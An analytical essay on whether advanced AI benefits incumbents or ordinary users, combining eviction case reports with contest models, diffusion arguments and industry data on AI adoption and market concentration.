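# Does advanced AI favour incumbents or ordinary users? Returns to capability, diffusion and defence

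## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Economists, security specialists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether the gains from better AI systems will go mainly to incumbents or spread to ordinary users. Incumbents are actors that already have large resources or a leading position, namely dominant firms, states and the leading AI developers. Ordinary users are the individuals and small organisations that use AI through a product, a paid interface or a downloaded model. Who gains most depends on how much more power an actor gets from a more capable system, how fast capabilities spread, and whether a weaker party with a good system can protect itself against a stronger party with a better one.

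A tenant who has fallen behind on the rent and cannot afford a lawyer faces eviction by a company that lets hundreds of flats. If both now use AI, who is better off than before?

Press reports give an example for each side of this dispute. Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, lost her first case over her mobile home with a court-appointed lawyer, Josh Marcus of The Independent reported. On appeal she represented herself and used the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity to go through the judge's decisions, research case law and draft responses. She overturned the eviction and avoided paying more than $70,000. In Raleigh, North Carolina, the landlord used the AI. Laura Mack owed $3,934.17 in November 2026 when an email from her apartment complex asked what date she could pay. She proposed 30 November, and a reply the same day accepted. Both emails came from the complex's AI assistant,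 according to Sukheja, in *Woman evicted from North Carolina home*, and the complex evicted her before that date. Its spokesman said that a court had sided with the complex on 23 October and that emails about the debt did not change the order.

White might have won without a chatbot, and neither case sets one side's AI against the other's. The Raleigh case does show that the better-placed party can win with worse AI because it holds a court order. Legal standing is one of the complementary assets, along with data, capital, staff and distribution, that an actor needs to turn AI output into results. Such unequal disputes are also common. Stanford law professor David Engstrom says in Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026) that people who defend themselves without a lawyer often face institutional plaintiffs such as banks.

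### Three questions in one

"Better off" can mean three things. The tenant may gain in absolute terms, compared with her own position before AI, or she may gain relative to the landlord. She may also gain control over the technology, or only the use of it.

AI can help someone in absolute terms without improving her position relative to a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tenants without lawyers win 20 of every 100 contested evictions, and that this rises to 35 when they start using AI. If landlords then adopt equally good AI, tenants are back at 20. The 15 extra wins were a positional gain, which comes from being ahead of a rival and disappears if the rival improves equally. Each tenant still gains in absolute terms, because she understands the court papers better than she used to and saves the price of a consultation.

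AI can also create work for others while gaining its user very little. In *AI generating 'exorbitant' claims for tenants*, a New Zealand property manager told the Otago Daily Times about a tenant's $40,000 claim, which ran to 215 pages and which he believed was AI-written. The firm's staff and the tribunal had to work through all of it, and after two hearings the tribunal awarded her $80 for a broken dryer. The manager is an interested party, and an adviser interviewed by the newspaper thought that more applications meant more access to justice, even if many users were still naive about the tool. *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (Bouzekrai, 2026), by a student adviser at a university housing clinic, describes a mixed case. A client arrived with nine legal grounds, all based on real problems, but the AI advice she brought was partly incomplete and partly wrong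 in ways she could not easily see.

The third question is about permission. Diffusion of use is the spread of the ability to use a technology. Diffusion of control is the spread of the ability to inspect, change and run it without its maker's permission. White had use but not control, so she could have done nothing if either company had raised its price or blocked legal questions in the middle of her appeal. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, gives its user much more control. *Concentrating Intelligence*, a working paper on competition among AI developers (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1, which users could modify and run themselves under a licence that excluded only companies with 700 million or more monthly users.

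Even that control has limits. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, finds that concentration rises upstream, from models to chips and raw materials, and cites earlier work on how talk of open models hides this. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that academic groups without industrial-scale computing can study smaller models and applications, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge developers' claims about frontier models (the most capable models at a given date).

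### Returns, leads and defences

Returns to capability are the extra benefit or power that an actor gets from an increase in the quality or quantity of the AI it uses. They diminish when each further unit adds less than the one before. Say a dispute between a tenant and a landlord contains ten legal points worth raising. A model finds six of them in its first hour of work, two more in the second and one more in the third. A tenant with two hours finds eight points, and a landlord who buys a hundred hours can find at most ten.

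Returns are superlinear when doubling the input more than doubles the result. Long chains of steps behave this way. If a job has ten steps and every one must succeed, a system that is 45% reliable at each step finishes about one job in 3,000, while a system that is 90% reliable finishes about one in three. Doubling the reliability of each step therefore raises the completion rate roughly a thousandfold (2 to the power of 10).

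Sam Altman, who is not a neutral party as chief executive of OpenAI, combined both shapes in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which implies diminishing returns, but that the socioeconomic value of intelligence is "super-exponential". The return on a buyer's money depends on how these two relationships combine. Suppose each doubling of resources adds one point of intelligence. Returns to money then diminish if each point multiplies value by less than 2, and increase if it multiplies value by more than 2. With a multiplier of 1.5, for example, doubling the budget raises value by only half, while with a multiplier of 3 it triples value. If growth were strictly super-exponential, the multiplier would eventually exceed 2. However, Altman's claim is about value to society, and the party that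 pays for the intelligence may not be the one that captures that value.

Diminishing returns do not guarantee the weaker side much in a contest. A landlord with ten good points may beat a tenant with eight every time, or only slightly more often than not. In models of conflict, decisiveness is how strongly a lead in resources raises the chance of winning. A landlord who outspends the tenant two to one might win 55% of the time if decisiveness is low and 95% if it is high.

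The weaker side may not need to win contests if it can protect itself cheaply. Asymmetric defence is protection that costs much less to put in place than to overcome, such as $10 of protection that takes $10,000 to break. More generally, the offence-defence balance is the relative cost of attacking and of protecting oneself with a given technology. The New Zealand manager was complaining about this balance when he said that AI has made claims cheap to file but they are still expensive to answer. In his case, the large party was the one defending.

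### Incumbents that build AI and incumbents that buy it

Some incumbents buy AI, such as a large landlord, a bank or a hospital chain, and others build it, such as OpenAI and Google. Some firms are in both groups, including Google, which also uses AI across its other businesses. Buyers and builders have different interests. A builder that competes on price wants both the landlord and its tenants as customers, and it decides which models to release, to whom and on what terms. The landlord may be using the same model as its tenants.

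The buyer has complementary assets, above all data. Korinek and Vipra give the example of a healthcare provider that fine-tunes a general model (trains it further for a particular purpose) on its own treatment records. A manufacturer can do the same with its records of machinery, product quality and supply chains, whereas a tenant may have only a lease and some emails.

Buyers can also depend on builders. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports that buyers who build products on the large models all complain of high switching costs. A bank could therefore gain an advantage over its customers while losing bargaining power to its AI supplier.

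### Karpathy's argument for ordinary users

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in *Power to the people* (April 2025) that most powerful technologies spread from the top down, reaching governments and armies first, then corporations, then individuals. His examples include electricity, computers, flight and GPS. Such technologies are scarce, expensive and hard to operate at first. He argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, had reversed the order. By then ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users, and the models cost little or nothing and worked in anyone's language.

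He gave three reasons why organisations were getting less out of them. The first was that the models had near-expert knowledge of almost everything, but it was shallow and they made mistakes. An organisation already employs engineers, lawyers and analysts, so a model makes it somewhat better at things it could already do. An individual is an expert in one field at most, so a model lets her do work she could not do at all before, such as writing an app, reading a legal document or analysing data.

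The second reason is complexity. Organisations have old computer systems, security protocols, privacy duties, regulators and a brand to protect, and much of this does not fit into the text a model can take in at once. They also have less room for error, and an employee could lose their job over one bad hallucination (a confident falsehood from the model). The third reason is inertia from culture, turf wars, retraining and bureaucracy.

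Karpathy did not expect this to hold unconditionally. He argued that how the benefits are divided depends heavily on what he called dynamic range, which is how much better an AI system a rich buyer can get than a poor one. In April 2025 he thought the range was close to zero, because Bill Gates talked to the same GPT-4o as everyone else. Training larger models on more data, letting a model work longer on each question, or combining many runs would widen it. Distillation, which trains a small model to mimic a large one, would narrow it. He wrote that "the moment money can buy dramatically better ChatGPT, things change." Large organisations would then buy more intelligence, and rich individuals would also pull away from everyone else.

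A toy example shows why that condition matters so much. On a scale of legal skill that starts at 0, the tenant scores 1, the landlord's lawyer 8 and a model 6. With the model, the tenant rises to 6 and the lawyer, who now drafts a little faster, to perhaps 8.5, so the gap falls from 7 to 2.5. If models then improve to 10 and everybody uses the same one, both sides score 10 and the gap disappears, even though the model's expertise is no longer shallow. But if $20 buys a model that scores 10 and $20,000 buys one that scores 15, a gap of 5 opens up, and it is due to money alone. Shallow expertise helped the tenant catch up, but once models surpass the experts, the size of the gap depends on dynamic range.

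The essay is one practitioner's observation of one moment. Its main figure is a count of users, which is a poor measure of benefit, and inertia wears off. A year later Karpathy described a wider gap. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on 10 April 2026, he contrasted OpenAI's free voice mode, which fumbled simple questions, with its top paid coding model, which could spend an hour restructuring a whole code base or find and exploit security flaws. Part of that gap exists because the voice mode ran on a much older model, and a company can update a free product. It may even have a financial reason to do so. The analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison had quoted that February, saw OpenAI's advertising plans partly as a way to give the latest models to the 90% or more of users who pay nothing. The gap also varies by field. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke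 on casual questions* puts the largest gains in code and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer. A tenant's legal argument is probably closer to writing and consulting, where progress has been harder to measure.

### The argument from scale

The opposing view starts from costs. Korinek and Vipra explain that pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of making a model, is a fixed cost, while answering each further question costs little. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, which comes to $130 per user for a million users and $1.30 for a hundred million. A developer can also sell the same model to many industries, for uses such as copyediting, coding and health advice. Large technology companies hold data that others cannot get, and researchers prefer employers with the computing power for cutting-edge work. The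 peer-reviewed version, Korinek and Vipra (2025), says only that these economies of scale and scope "may create a tendency" towards concentration.

Others think the advantage reinforces itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes a cycle in which computing power improves models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the argument that incumbents can also squeeze new laboratories through bundling, exclusive supply and control of the channels to customers. The R Street Institute adds that leading AI firms often help write the rules for their own industry, and that safety rules can then keep competitors out.

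The boldest version extends beyond AI developers to anyone with capital. It has long been an open empirical question whether large hedge funds beat small ones, or large technology companies beat small ones. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) predicts, on theoretical grounds, that AI will give the large ones the advantage because it makes it easier to extract value from information and makes capital matter more. Some cases don't fit this prediction easily. *AI and the Economy* (2026) also expects AI-intensive industries to concentrate, but it cites a press report on Medvi, a telehealth company with two employees that was reportedly heading for about $1.8 billion in annual revenue. Medvi shows that a tiny firm can reach enormous scale with AI, but it is much weaker evidence about the typical small firm.

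Karpathy writes about who benefits from using AI, and Korinek and Vipra write mostly about who sells it, so both could be right. In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among developers. Sixteen laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered running costs. But the same developers depended on a concentrated chip market, in which Nvidia had, by one estimate, 98% of sales for data centres. Someone who rents a model under these conditions gets a good one cheaply but has almost no control over it. The two accounts conflict if concentrated suppliers raise prices, keep their best models for themselves or a few customers, or start to compete with the businesses that buy from them.

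### What kinds of evidence there are

Six kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Formal models show what follows if contests have a given decisiveness, but that decisiveness has to be measured separately. Historical comparisons show how earlier technologies moved power between states, armies and citizens, though the cases are few and each differs from AI in important ways. Controlled experiments can isolate a tool's effect on people's results, usually on short tasks that the researchers picked. Market and laboratory data show what money buys at a given date, but not how people use it. Records of use show what people and firms do, but seldom what would have happened without AI. Security evaluations measure what a system can attack or protect under test conditions, which leave out ordinary lapses such as missed software updates.

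## Models of contests: when an advantage grows and when it shrinks

The economist Jack Hirshleifer says in *The Dark Side of the Force* that people can make a living through production and exchange, which add to total wealth, or through conflict, which only moves wealth from one party to another and destroys some of it in the process. His examples of conflict include non-violent ones such as lawsuits, strikes and manoeuvres for promotion. A tenant who asks a chatbot to explain her lease gains something without taking anything from her landlord. Contest models don't apply there, but they do apply if she uses the chatbot to beat him in court, because her gain is then his loss.

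### Two formulas for who wins

Most of these models use a formula from the economist Gordon Tullock. If the stronger side commits resources x and the weaker side commits y, the stronger side wins with probability

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

where m is decisiveness. With resources of 10 against 1, the stronger side wins with probability 0.76 if m is 0.5, 0.91 if m is 1 and 0.99 if m is 2. With equal resources the chance is one half whatever m is. A landlord who outspends a tenant two to one wins 55% of the time at an m of about 0.3, and 95% of the time at about 4.2.

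A higher m can be understood as less luck in the contest. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), describes a derivation in which each side's performance is its resources multiplied by a random number, and the better performance wins. The less those random numbers vary, the higher m is. A hearing before a rushed judge probably has a low m, while a chess match between two computers probably has a high one.

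*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) shows that returns to effort in this formula depend on m. If m is 1 or less, they diminish throughout. If m is above 1, they increase at first but always start to diminish before the two sides are level. At an m of 3, for example, they start to diminish when a side has about 79% of its rival's resources and a one-in-three chance of winning. A side that is already ahead therefore gets less from each further unit of effort, and only a side that is behind can get increasing returns.

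Hirshleifer thought this was wrong for war, where going from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more makes an enormous difference. He proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' resources, not on their ratio. In its simplest version,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − y)))

and returns increase right up to the point where the sides are level. He cites a study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War whose curves mostly turn close to that point.

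The two forms also differ in what happens to a side that commits nothing. In the ratio form it loses everything to any opponent who commits something, while in the difference form it keeps some chance of winning, or some share of the prize. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit open battlefields with full information, and the difference form to fit conflicts where the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. He thought the same distinction applied to lawsuits and political campaigns. A tenant with legal protections that a landlord can't easily get around is in a contest closer to the difference form.

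### Three ways AI could enter

AI could change these odds in at least three ways, which don't all favour the same side. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose AI doubles what everyone achieves per hour of work. In the ratio form, the chances of winning stay the same, because 20 against 2 is the same ratio as 10 against 1. In the difference form, the stronger side gains at the weaker side's expense. At 2 against 1, the stronger side wins with probability 0.73. When both sides double to 4 against 2, the gap also doubles and the probability rises to 0.88.

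Now suppose AI gives each side the same fixed amount of extra help. If the sides start at 10 and 1, adding 9 to each makes them 19 and 10. In the ratio form with m at 1, the stronger side's chance of winning falls from 0.91 to 0.66. In the difference form, its chance stays the same. Karpathy's argument for ordinary users amounts to the additive case in the ratio form, because the same chatbot adds a lot to what an individual had and little to what a big organisation had.

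Whether AI adds to each side's resources or multiplies them in practice depends on how people use it. Resources in these models need not be money. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) point out that effort can be produced from many purchased inputs, and AI would be one of them. If each side has one legal question and one chatbot, AI adds to their resources. But a firm with 100 employees can give each of them a copy, which multiplies its resources. The multiplier may also be larger for the firm than for its opponent if the firm buys a better model or has better data. If the firm's resources triple from 10 to 30 while its opponent's rise only from 1 to 1.5, the ratio between them doubles from 10 to 20, and the firm's chance of winning rises from 0.91 to 0.95.

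The choice between the two formulas depends partly on what one measures. Altman claims that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources behind it. If that is right, and contests depend on the difference in intelligence, the result is the ratio form again, with money in place of x and y. The same contest could therefore be one of differences when measured by model capability, where general progress helps the leader, and one of ratios when measured by budgets, where doubling every budget changes nothing.

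### The paradox of power

All these examples took each side's resources as given. In practice each side decides how much to put into the fight, and this can help the weaker side a great deal. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observed that poorer or smaller contenders often gain on richer ones, and argued that this happens because they have more reason to fight. They put a larger share of their resources into the conflict, and the richer side gains ground only if the conflict is decisive enough.

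This is because, in the ratio form, when one side has committed ten times as much effort as the other, a small extra effort by the weaker side moves the odds ten times as far as the same extra effort by the stronger side, at any value of m.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas work through a full version of the model. Two sides each divide their resources between producing goods and fighting over everything that both produce. Because they are after the same prize, and each gives up the same amount of production for a unit of fighting, they put the same amount into the fight even if one is richer. If they have 2 and 1, and m is 1, each puts in 0.75. That leaves 1.25 and 0.25 for production, a total of 1.5, and with an even chance of winning each side expects 0.75, so the two-to-one advantage disappears. However, they would have had 2 and 1 if each had kept what it could produce, so both are worse off,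 and the poorer side has drawn level by losing less.

This complete levelling happens only if the poorer side has more than m/(2+m) of the richer side's resources, which is one third when m is 1. Below that, the poorer side puts everything into the fight and still commits less than the richer side. Solving Garfinkel and Skaperdas's equations for starting resources of 10 against 1 gives the following expected incomes.

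| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side | Poorer side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 0.7 | about 10 to 1 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 15 to 1 |

When m is above about 3, the paradox fails and the richer side ends up further ahead than it began. If the starting resources are 2 against 1, that threshold is about 4.3. Above an m of about 2.3, the poorer side ends with less than the 1 it started with, even though the ratio still moves in its favour until m reaches the level at which the paradox fails.

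AI could turn a levelling process into one that widens the gap if it made contests much more decisive, for instance by removing the human errors that sometimes let a weaker side win. Nobody knows whether AI has this effect. It could also make some contests less decisive. For example, if both sides' legal filings became so polished that a judge couldn't tell them apart, the outcome would be closer to chance.

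In the same model, the side that is better at producing goods is less likely to win the conflict, because its time is worth more elsewhere. If one side is four times as productive and m is 1, the less productive side wins two times out of three. The New Zealand tenant's claim, which tied up a property firm's paid staff, fits this pattern. An AI system that made an incumbent more productive in ordinary business but not in disputes would increase the output it gives up for each hour spent on disputes. AI that also writes the incumbent's legal replies would remove most of that effect.

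Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 subjects who chose between production and conflict. Most behaviour was close to what the model predicts for people who pursue their own interest and don't cooperate. Subjects cooperated somewhat more than predicted, especially when they kept the same partner throughout rather than changing partners each round. The results support the model's account of how people choose, at least in a laboratory where the experimenters fix the rules of the contest.

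The bigger weakness is that the model assumes everything can be won or lost in the contest. A tenant can't sue for her landlord's other flats, and most of what a large company owns is safe from most of its opponents. The result also holds only if both sides are indifferent to risk and neither side's production depends on the other's. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that if either assumption fails, the side with more resources has the better chance of winning. A tenant facing eviction is rarely indifferent to risk, so complete levelling seems unlikely in her case, though some of the effect may remain.

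### Contests that end in a settlement

Most disputes don't end in a fight, but the odds of winning one still affect what each side gets. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if open conflict would destroy part of what is at stake, both sides do better by agreeing on a division in advance, though neither will accept less than it expects to get from fighting.

Cheaper conflict does not always help the weaker side, even if the odds stay the same. Suppose a landlord and a tenant dispute $10,000, the landlord would win with probability 0.91, and fighting would use up 30% of the money. The landlord expects about $6,360 from a fight and the tenant about $640, so both would do better with any settlement that gives the tenant between $640 and $3,640. If AI then halves both sides' legal bills and also saves some of the other costs, so that fighting uses up only 10%, the range shrinks to about $820 to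 $1,820. The lowest settlement worth accepting for the tenant rises slightly, but the best she can hope for halves, because the landlord now has much less reason to avoid court.

Two sides that expect to settle still have an incentive to prepare for a fight. If they expect to divide the prize according to their chances of winning, they spend the same amount on arming as if they expected to fight. If AI improves a side's chances, both may feel they have to buy it, and the advantage it gives each over the other can cancel out.

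### Leads that compound

So far each contest has been a single event, but an incumbent that wins one can spend its winnings on the next, so its lead may grow over time. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2025) models several players who accumulate power, and the outcome depends heavily on the gap between them at the start. If they are closely matched, all have strong incentives to invest and they stay level. A player who starts far ahead has only a weak incentive to invest but pulls away anyway, because the costs of catching up rise too steeply for the others.

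Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a simpler and more general argument in *Balance of power* (December 2025). With economies of scale, someone with twice your resources can make more than twice your progress. Next year they have, say, 2.02 times your resources, and if this continues the strongest actor eventually dominates. He thought two forces had prevented this for most of history. Large organisations suffer from diseconomies of scale, such as internal conflicts, poor communication and the difficulty of operating over long distances. Knowledge also diffuses when workers change jobs, poorer countries catch up by trading with richer ones, and rivals take products apart to see how they work.

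Buterin makes his argument in words, but it can be written as a formula. Each side's resources, x, grow every year by g·x^(1+e), where g sets the general speed of growth and e measures how much scale helps. The follower also gains d times the gap between the two, where d is the rate of diffusion. Suppose g = 0.1, e = 0.15, and the leader starts with 2 and the follower with 1. After one year without diffusion, the leader has 2.222 and the follower has 1.1, which gives Buterin's ratio of 2.02.

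The gap, measured as a ratio, closes if d exceeds about 0.011, meaning that the follower picks up just over 1% of the difference each year. For the absolute gap to close, d has to be about 0.12, so a follower can catch up in relative terms for a long time while the absolute gap grows. With diseconomies of scale, e is negative, so the leader grows more slowly in percentage terms and the ratio falls even without diffusion.

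The threshold for d rises in proportion to g. If growth is ten times as fast, the follower has to gain 11% of the difference each year instead of 1.1%. Without any diffusion, and with growth treated as continuous, a lead of 2 to 1 takes about 32 years to become 4 to 1 at the original speed, and about three years at ten times the speed. The threshold also rises as both sides get richer. At 20 against 10, which is still a ratio of two, d has to exceed about 1.5%. So a rate of diffusion that was enough in the past may become too low even if nobody reduces it.

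Buterin gave three reasons to think the balance has already shifted, and each corresponds to one of these parameters. Technical progress is faster, which raises g. Automation lets a few people run a worldwide operation with less of the work of coordinating staff, which raises e. And companies can now sell products that customers can use but not inspect or change, which lowers d. Buying a machine used to give people a chance to learn how it worked, which is much less true of using a chatbot on a company's servers. Buterin thought it was mainly the diffusion of control that had weakened, since ideas do spread quickly over the internet.

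His remedy was to force more diffusion. He pointed to measures governments have already tried, sometimes for other reasons: the European Union's requirement of a common charging port, China's rules that made foreign firms share technology, and the United States' attempted ban on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, which a federal court struck down before it took effect. He also suggested two taxes. One would rise with how proprietary a product is and fall to zero if the maker shared the technology. The other would apply to intellectual property. Owners would name their own valuation, pay tax on it and have to sell to anyone who offered that price, so a low valuation would save tax but risk losing the patent. Diffusion could also come, with less help from governments, from tools that plug into a dominant product without its owner's permission, such as an alternative app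 for a social network.

The usual objection to forced diffusion is that firms invest less if they have to share the results. In the formula, it would then raise d and lower g. Both changes narrow the lead, but the lower g also slows everyone's growth, and an ordinary user who cares about absolute gains might prefer to stay further behind in a faster-growing economy. Sharing a technology also spreads its dangers, which is why Buterin paired sharing with proposals for better defence. The formula also omits cooperation between the leaders. If the three largest firms share technology only with each other, diffusion is high among them but little of the technology reaches ordinary users.

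### Does more intelligence keep paying?

Everything above depends on how much an actor's effective strength grows when it has more AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that economists should think about the marginal returns to intelligence, as they do for labour or land, and ask which other factors limit what a very intelligent system can do.

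"Machines of Loving Grace" lists five limits on what greater intelligence can achieve. Experiments, machines and cells run at their own speed. Some fields lack data that more thinking can't supply. Some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. People impose limits through laws, habits and reluctance. Physical laws limit what anyone can build. In a lease dispute, a landlord with a hundred times the tenant's computing power still has to wait for the same hearing date and argue from the same lease before the same judge.

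Amodei still expected intelligence to get around many of these limits over time, for example by designing experiments that need fewer steps, and he thought AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He was writing about benefits to society, though, and in a contest between rivals it matters who owns the scarce factors. A court's calendar holds up both sides equally, but the incumbent may already have scarce data, staff or permission to operate, and better AI then makes these complementary assets more valuable.

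For example, suppose effort is the product of AI raised to the power 0.3 and everything else raised to the power 0.7. An incumbent with ten times as much AI as its rival, and the same amount of everything else, then has only twice the effort. If m is 1, it wins with probability 0.67, compared with 0.91 if it had ten times the effort.

In some contests, though, even 1% more effort is enough to win. The first to file gets the patent, and the highest bidder gets the company. Hirshleifer notes that the ratio form becomes this kind of all-or-nothing contest as m goes to infinity. Someone with a 1% lead wins with probability 0.502 if m is 1, 0.73 if m is 100 and 0.99 if m is 500. In the example with AI raised to the power 0.3, where the incumbent has twice the effort, an m of 10 gives the incumbent a probability of 0.999. Diminishing returns shrink the lead in effort, but a higher m makes that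 lead count for more, so the product of 0.3 and m determines how much a lead in AI raises the chance of winning.

That reply is strong in fields such as high-frequency trading, where a slightly faster trader can take the same trade every time. It is weaker where there are many prizes. The second-best lawyer still has clients, and a shop with the second-best website still sells things. A tiny lead is also easy to lose, so a contest with a very high m can produce a series of different winners unless winning brings resources for the next round.

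More decisive contests also consume more resources. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, two equal sides each put half of their resources into fighting when m is 1 and three quarters when m is 3, and neither gains an advantage. Some of that spending would go to AI developers, who sell to both sides.

The weaker side may also decide not to compete. In Hirshleifer's example of the difference form, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The side that values it more commits about 66, the other commits nothing, and the prize splits roughly 93 to 7. This can't happen in the ratio form, where some effort is always worthwhile. The example fairly describes a tenant who never answers the summons because she expects to lose anyway. If cheap AI persuades her to turn up, that could change the outcome more than any improvement in how well she argues.

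### Why the parameters matter

The models don't settle the central dispute because their results depend on parameters that few people have measured. In 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of the contest function, and they contrasted this with ordinary production functions. One can't tell whether the paradox of power applies to a given kind of dispute without an estimate of m, or whether a rate of diffusion is fast enough without knowing g and e.

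Even a good record of wins and losses may not show how strongly resources affect outcomes. Suppose landlords have ten times the resources of tenants and win 91% of cases. That fits the ratio form with an m of 1 and a neutral court, but it fits equally well with an m of 0.5 and rules that would let landlords win 76% of cases against equally resourced tenants. If AI removed the whole difference in resources, tenants would win half their cases under the first explanation and about a quarter under the second. Telling the two apart requires comparing cases with different resource gaps under the same law.

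A single m may also be the wrong way to describe a legal dispute, which includes evidence, procedure, negotiation and sometimes publicity. A side can be strong in one of these and weak in another. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric* (2026) models two unequal contestants who fight several battles at once, and calls such contests "understudied". A chatbot might help a tenant a great deal with procedure but not at all with a missing receipt. The value of that help depends on whether she needs to win one of these battles or most of them.

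## Models of firms and their check against industry data

Few people have measured how much resources affect the outcome of a lawsuit, but competition between companies is easier to measure because sales show who gained and who lost. Economists have modelled how AI changes this competition, and one group has made a first, rough comparison with data on American industries. Most of these models cover firms that use AI, such as retailers, manufacturers and banks. The market for AI models, where developers such as OpenAI and Google compete, has different costs and may end up with a different structure.

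### Large firms adopt first, smaller ones follow

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) models an economy of firms that differ in productivity. It is a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, still labelled an incomplete draft. In the model, more productive firms are larger, and they charge a higher markup (the ratio of price to the cost of making one more unit) because their customers are less sensitive to price. To use AI, a firm must pay a fixed cost, which stands for things like reorganising work and training staff. It can then buy as much AI as it likes at the market price.

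A fixed cost matters less to a firm with more sales to spread it over. Suppose adopting AI costs $10,000 and saves 5% of sales. Adoption then pays off for firms with sales above $200,000. If AI becomes cheaper to use and the saving rises to 10%, the cut-off falls to $100,000.

Cheaper AI therefore has two effects. The large firms that already use it use more of it, which lowers their production costs and lets them take customers from other firms. Some smaller firms also start using it and win customers back. While AI is expensive, few smaller firms adopt it, so the large adopters gain market share. Once it is cheap enough, the second effect is larger and the large adopters lose share.

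In a toy example, one large firm sells 40 units, six small firms sell 10 each, and adopting AI raises a firm's sales by half. If only the large firm adopts AI, its market share rises from 40% to 50%. If three of the small firms also adopt it, the large firm's share is 44%, and if all six do, it returns to 40%. The large firm's extra share was positional, meaning that it depended on rivals not having AI, but the firm still sells 60 units instead of the original 40.

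With the model's parameters set to match American data, the sales share of the top 10% of firms peaks when about 15% of firms have adopted AI. The Census Bureau survey that the paper uses put adoption at about 18% around the end of 2025, so Firooz and his co-authors expect concentration to fall from here. They get the same rise and fall if the fixed cost drops instead of the price of AI, but for a different reason. Existing adopters gain almost nothing because they have already paid the fixed cost. Concentration still rises at first because the next firms to adopt are also in the top 10%, then falls once adoption spreads beyond them.

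This forecast rests on a small margin, because the calibrated model has 15.2% of firms using AI rather than 18%, which is almost exactly at the model's peak. The paper also cites a survey of executives in four countries in which about 70% of firms reported using AI. Whether the United States is past the peak, and by how much, depends on what counts as adoption.

The result also depends on every firm buying the same AI at the same price. In Karpathy's terms, the dynamic range is zero, so a large firm can buy more AI than a small one but not better AI. If developers sold their best systems only to the largest customers, small firms would gain less from adopting, and the fall in concentration might come later or not at all. The model also has a fixed set of firms, with no start-ups or bankruptcies, and their productivity does not vary much. It probably has no firm like Amazon, since a firm two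 standard deviations above the median is only 22% more productive than the median.

Customers might not get the whole benefit even if concentration falls. When AI itself gets cheaper, the average markup in the model keeps rising, because adopters keep part of what they save. Prices can still fall. If a product's cost drops from $10 to $8 and its price from $12 to $10, the markup rises from 1.2 to 1.25 and the customer pays $2 less. If adoption spreads because the fixed cost falls, the average markup rises and then falls, much as concentration does.

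### What happened in American industries

To test this, Firooz and colleagues searched online job adverts for AI-related keywords and calculated the share of AI jobs in each industry. They compared the growth of that share with changes in concentration and markups among the listed firms in the Compustat database. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the growth of the AI job share. The concentration index is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in an industry.

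| Outcome | 5+ firms, 2010–2018 | 5+ firms, 2019–2025 | All industries, 2010–2018 | All industries, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | 0.081 | 0.001 | 0.056 | −0.018 |
| Concentration index (log) | 0.262 | 0.006 | 0.204 | −0.025 |
| Markup (log) | 0.052 | 0.042 | −0.002 | 0.035 |

In the earlier period, one standard deviation more growth in AI hiring was associated with a rise of about 8 percentage points in the top firm's share and a concentration index about 30% higher. Both links disappeared in the later period. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the change, because the later data are hard to reconcile with a rise in the top firm's share of more than about 3 percentage points. However, the main sample has fewer than 90 industries in only 13 broad sectors, so its margins of error are less reliable than they look.

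The finding on markups is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes the link as positive throughout, but in the earlier period it is positive only in industries with at least five listed firms, and only weakly significant there. Across all 170 industries, the early link is practically zero. The later link is positive in both samples.

These results fit the model only in part. A link of zero means that AI-intensive industries stopped becoming more concentrated relative to others, but it doesn't show that they became less concentrated. The timing also fits poorly. Adoption was rising fast and reached about 18% only at the end of the later period, so the economy presumably spent most of 2019 to 2025 below the model's 15% peak, when concentration should still have been rising. Some industries may have passed their own peak much earlier, but the paper doesn't sort industries by their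 level of adoption.

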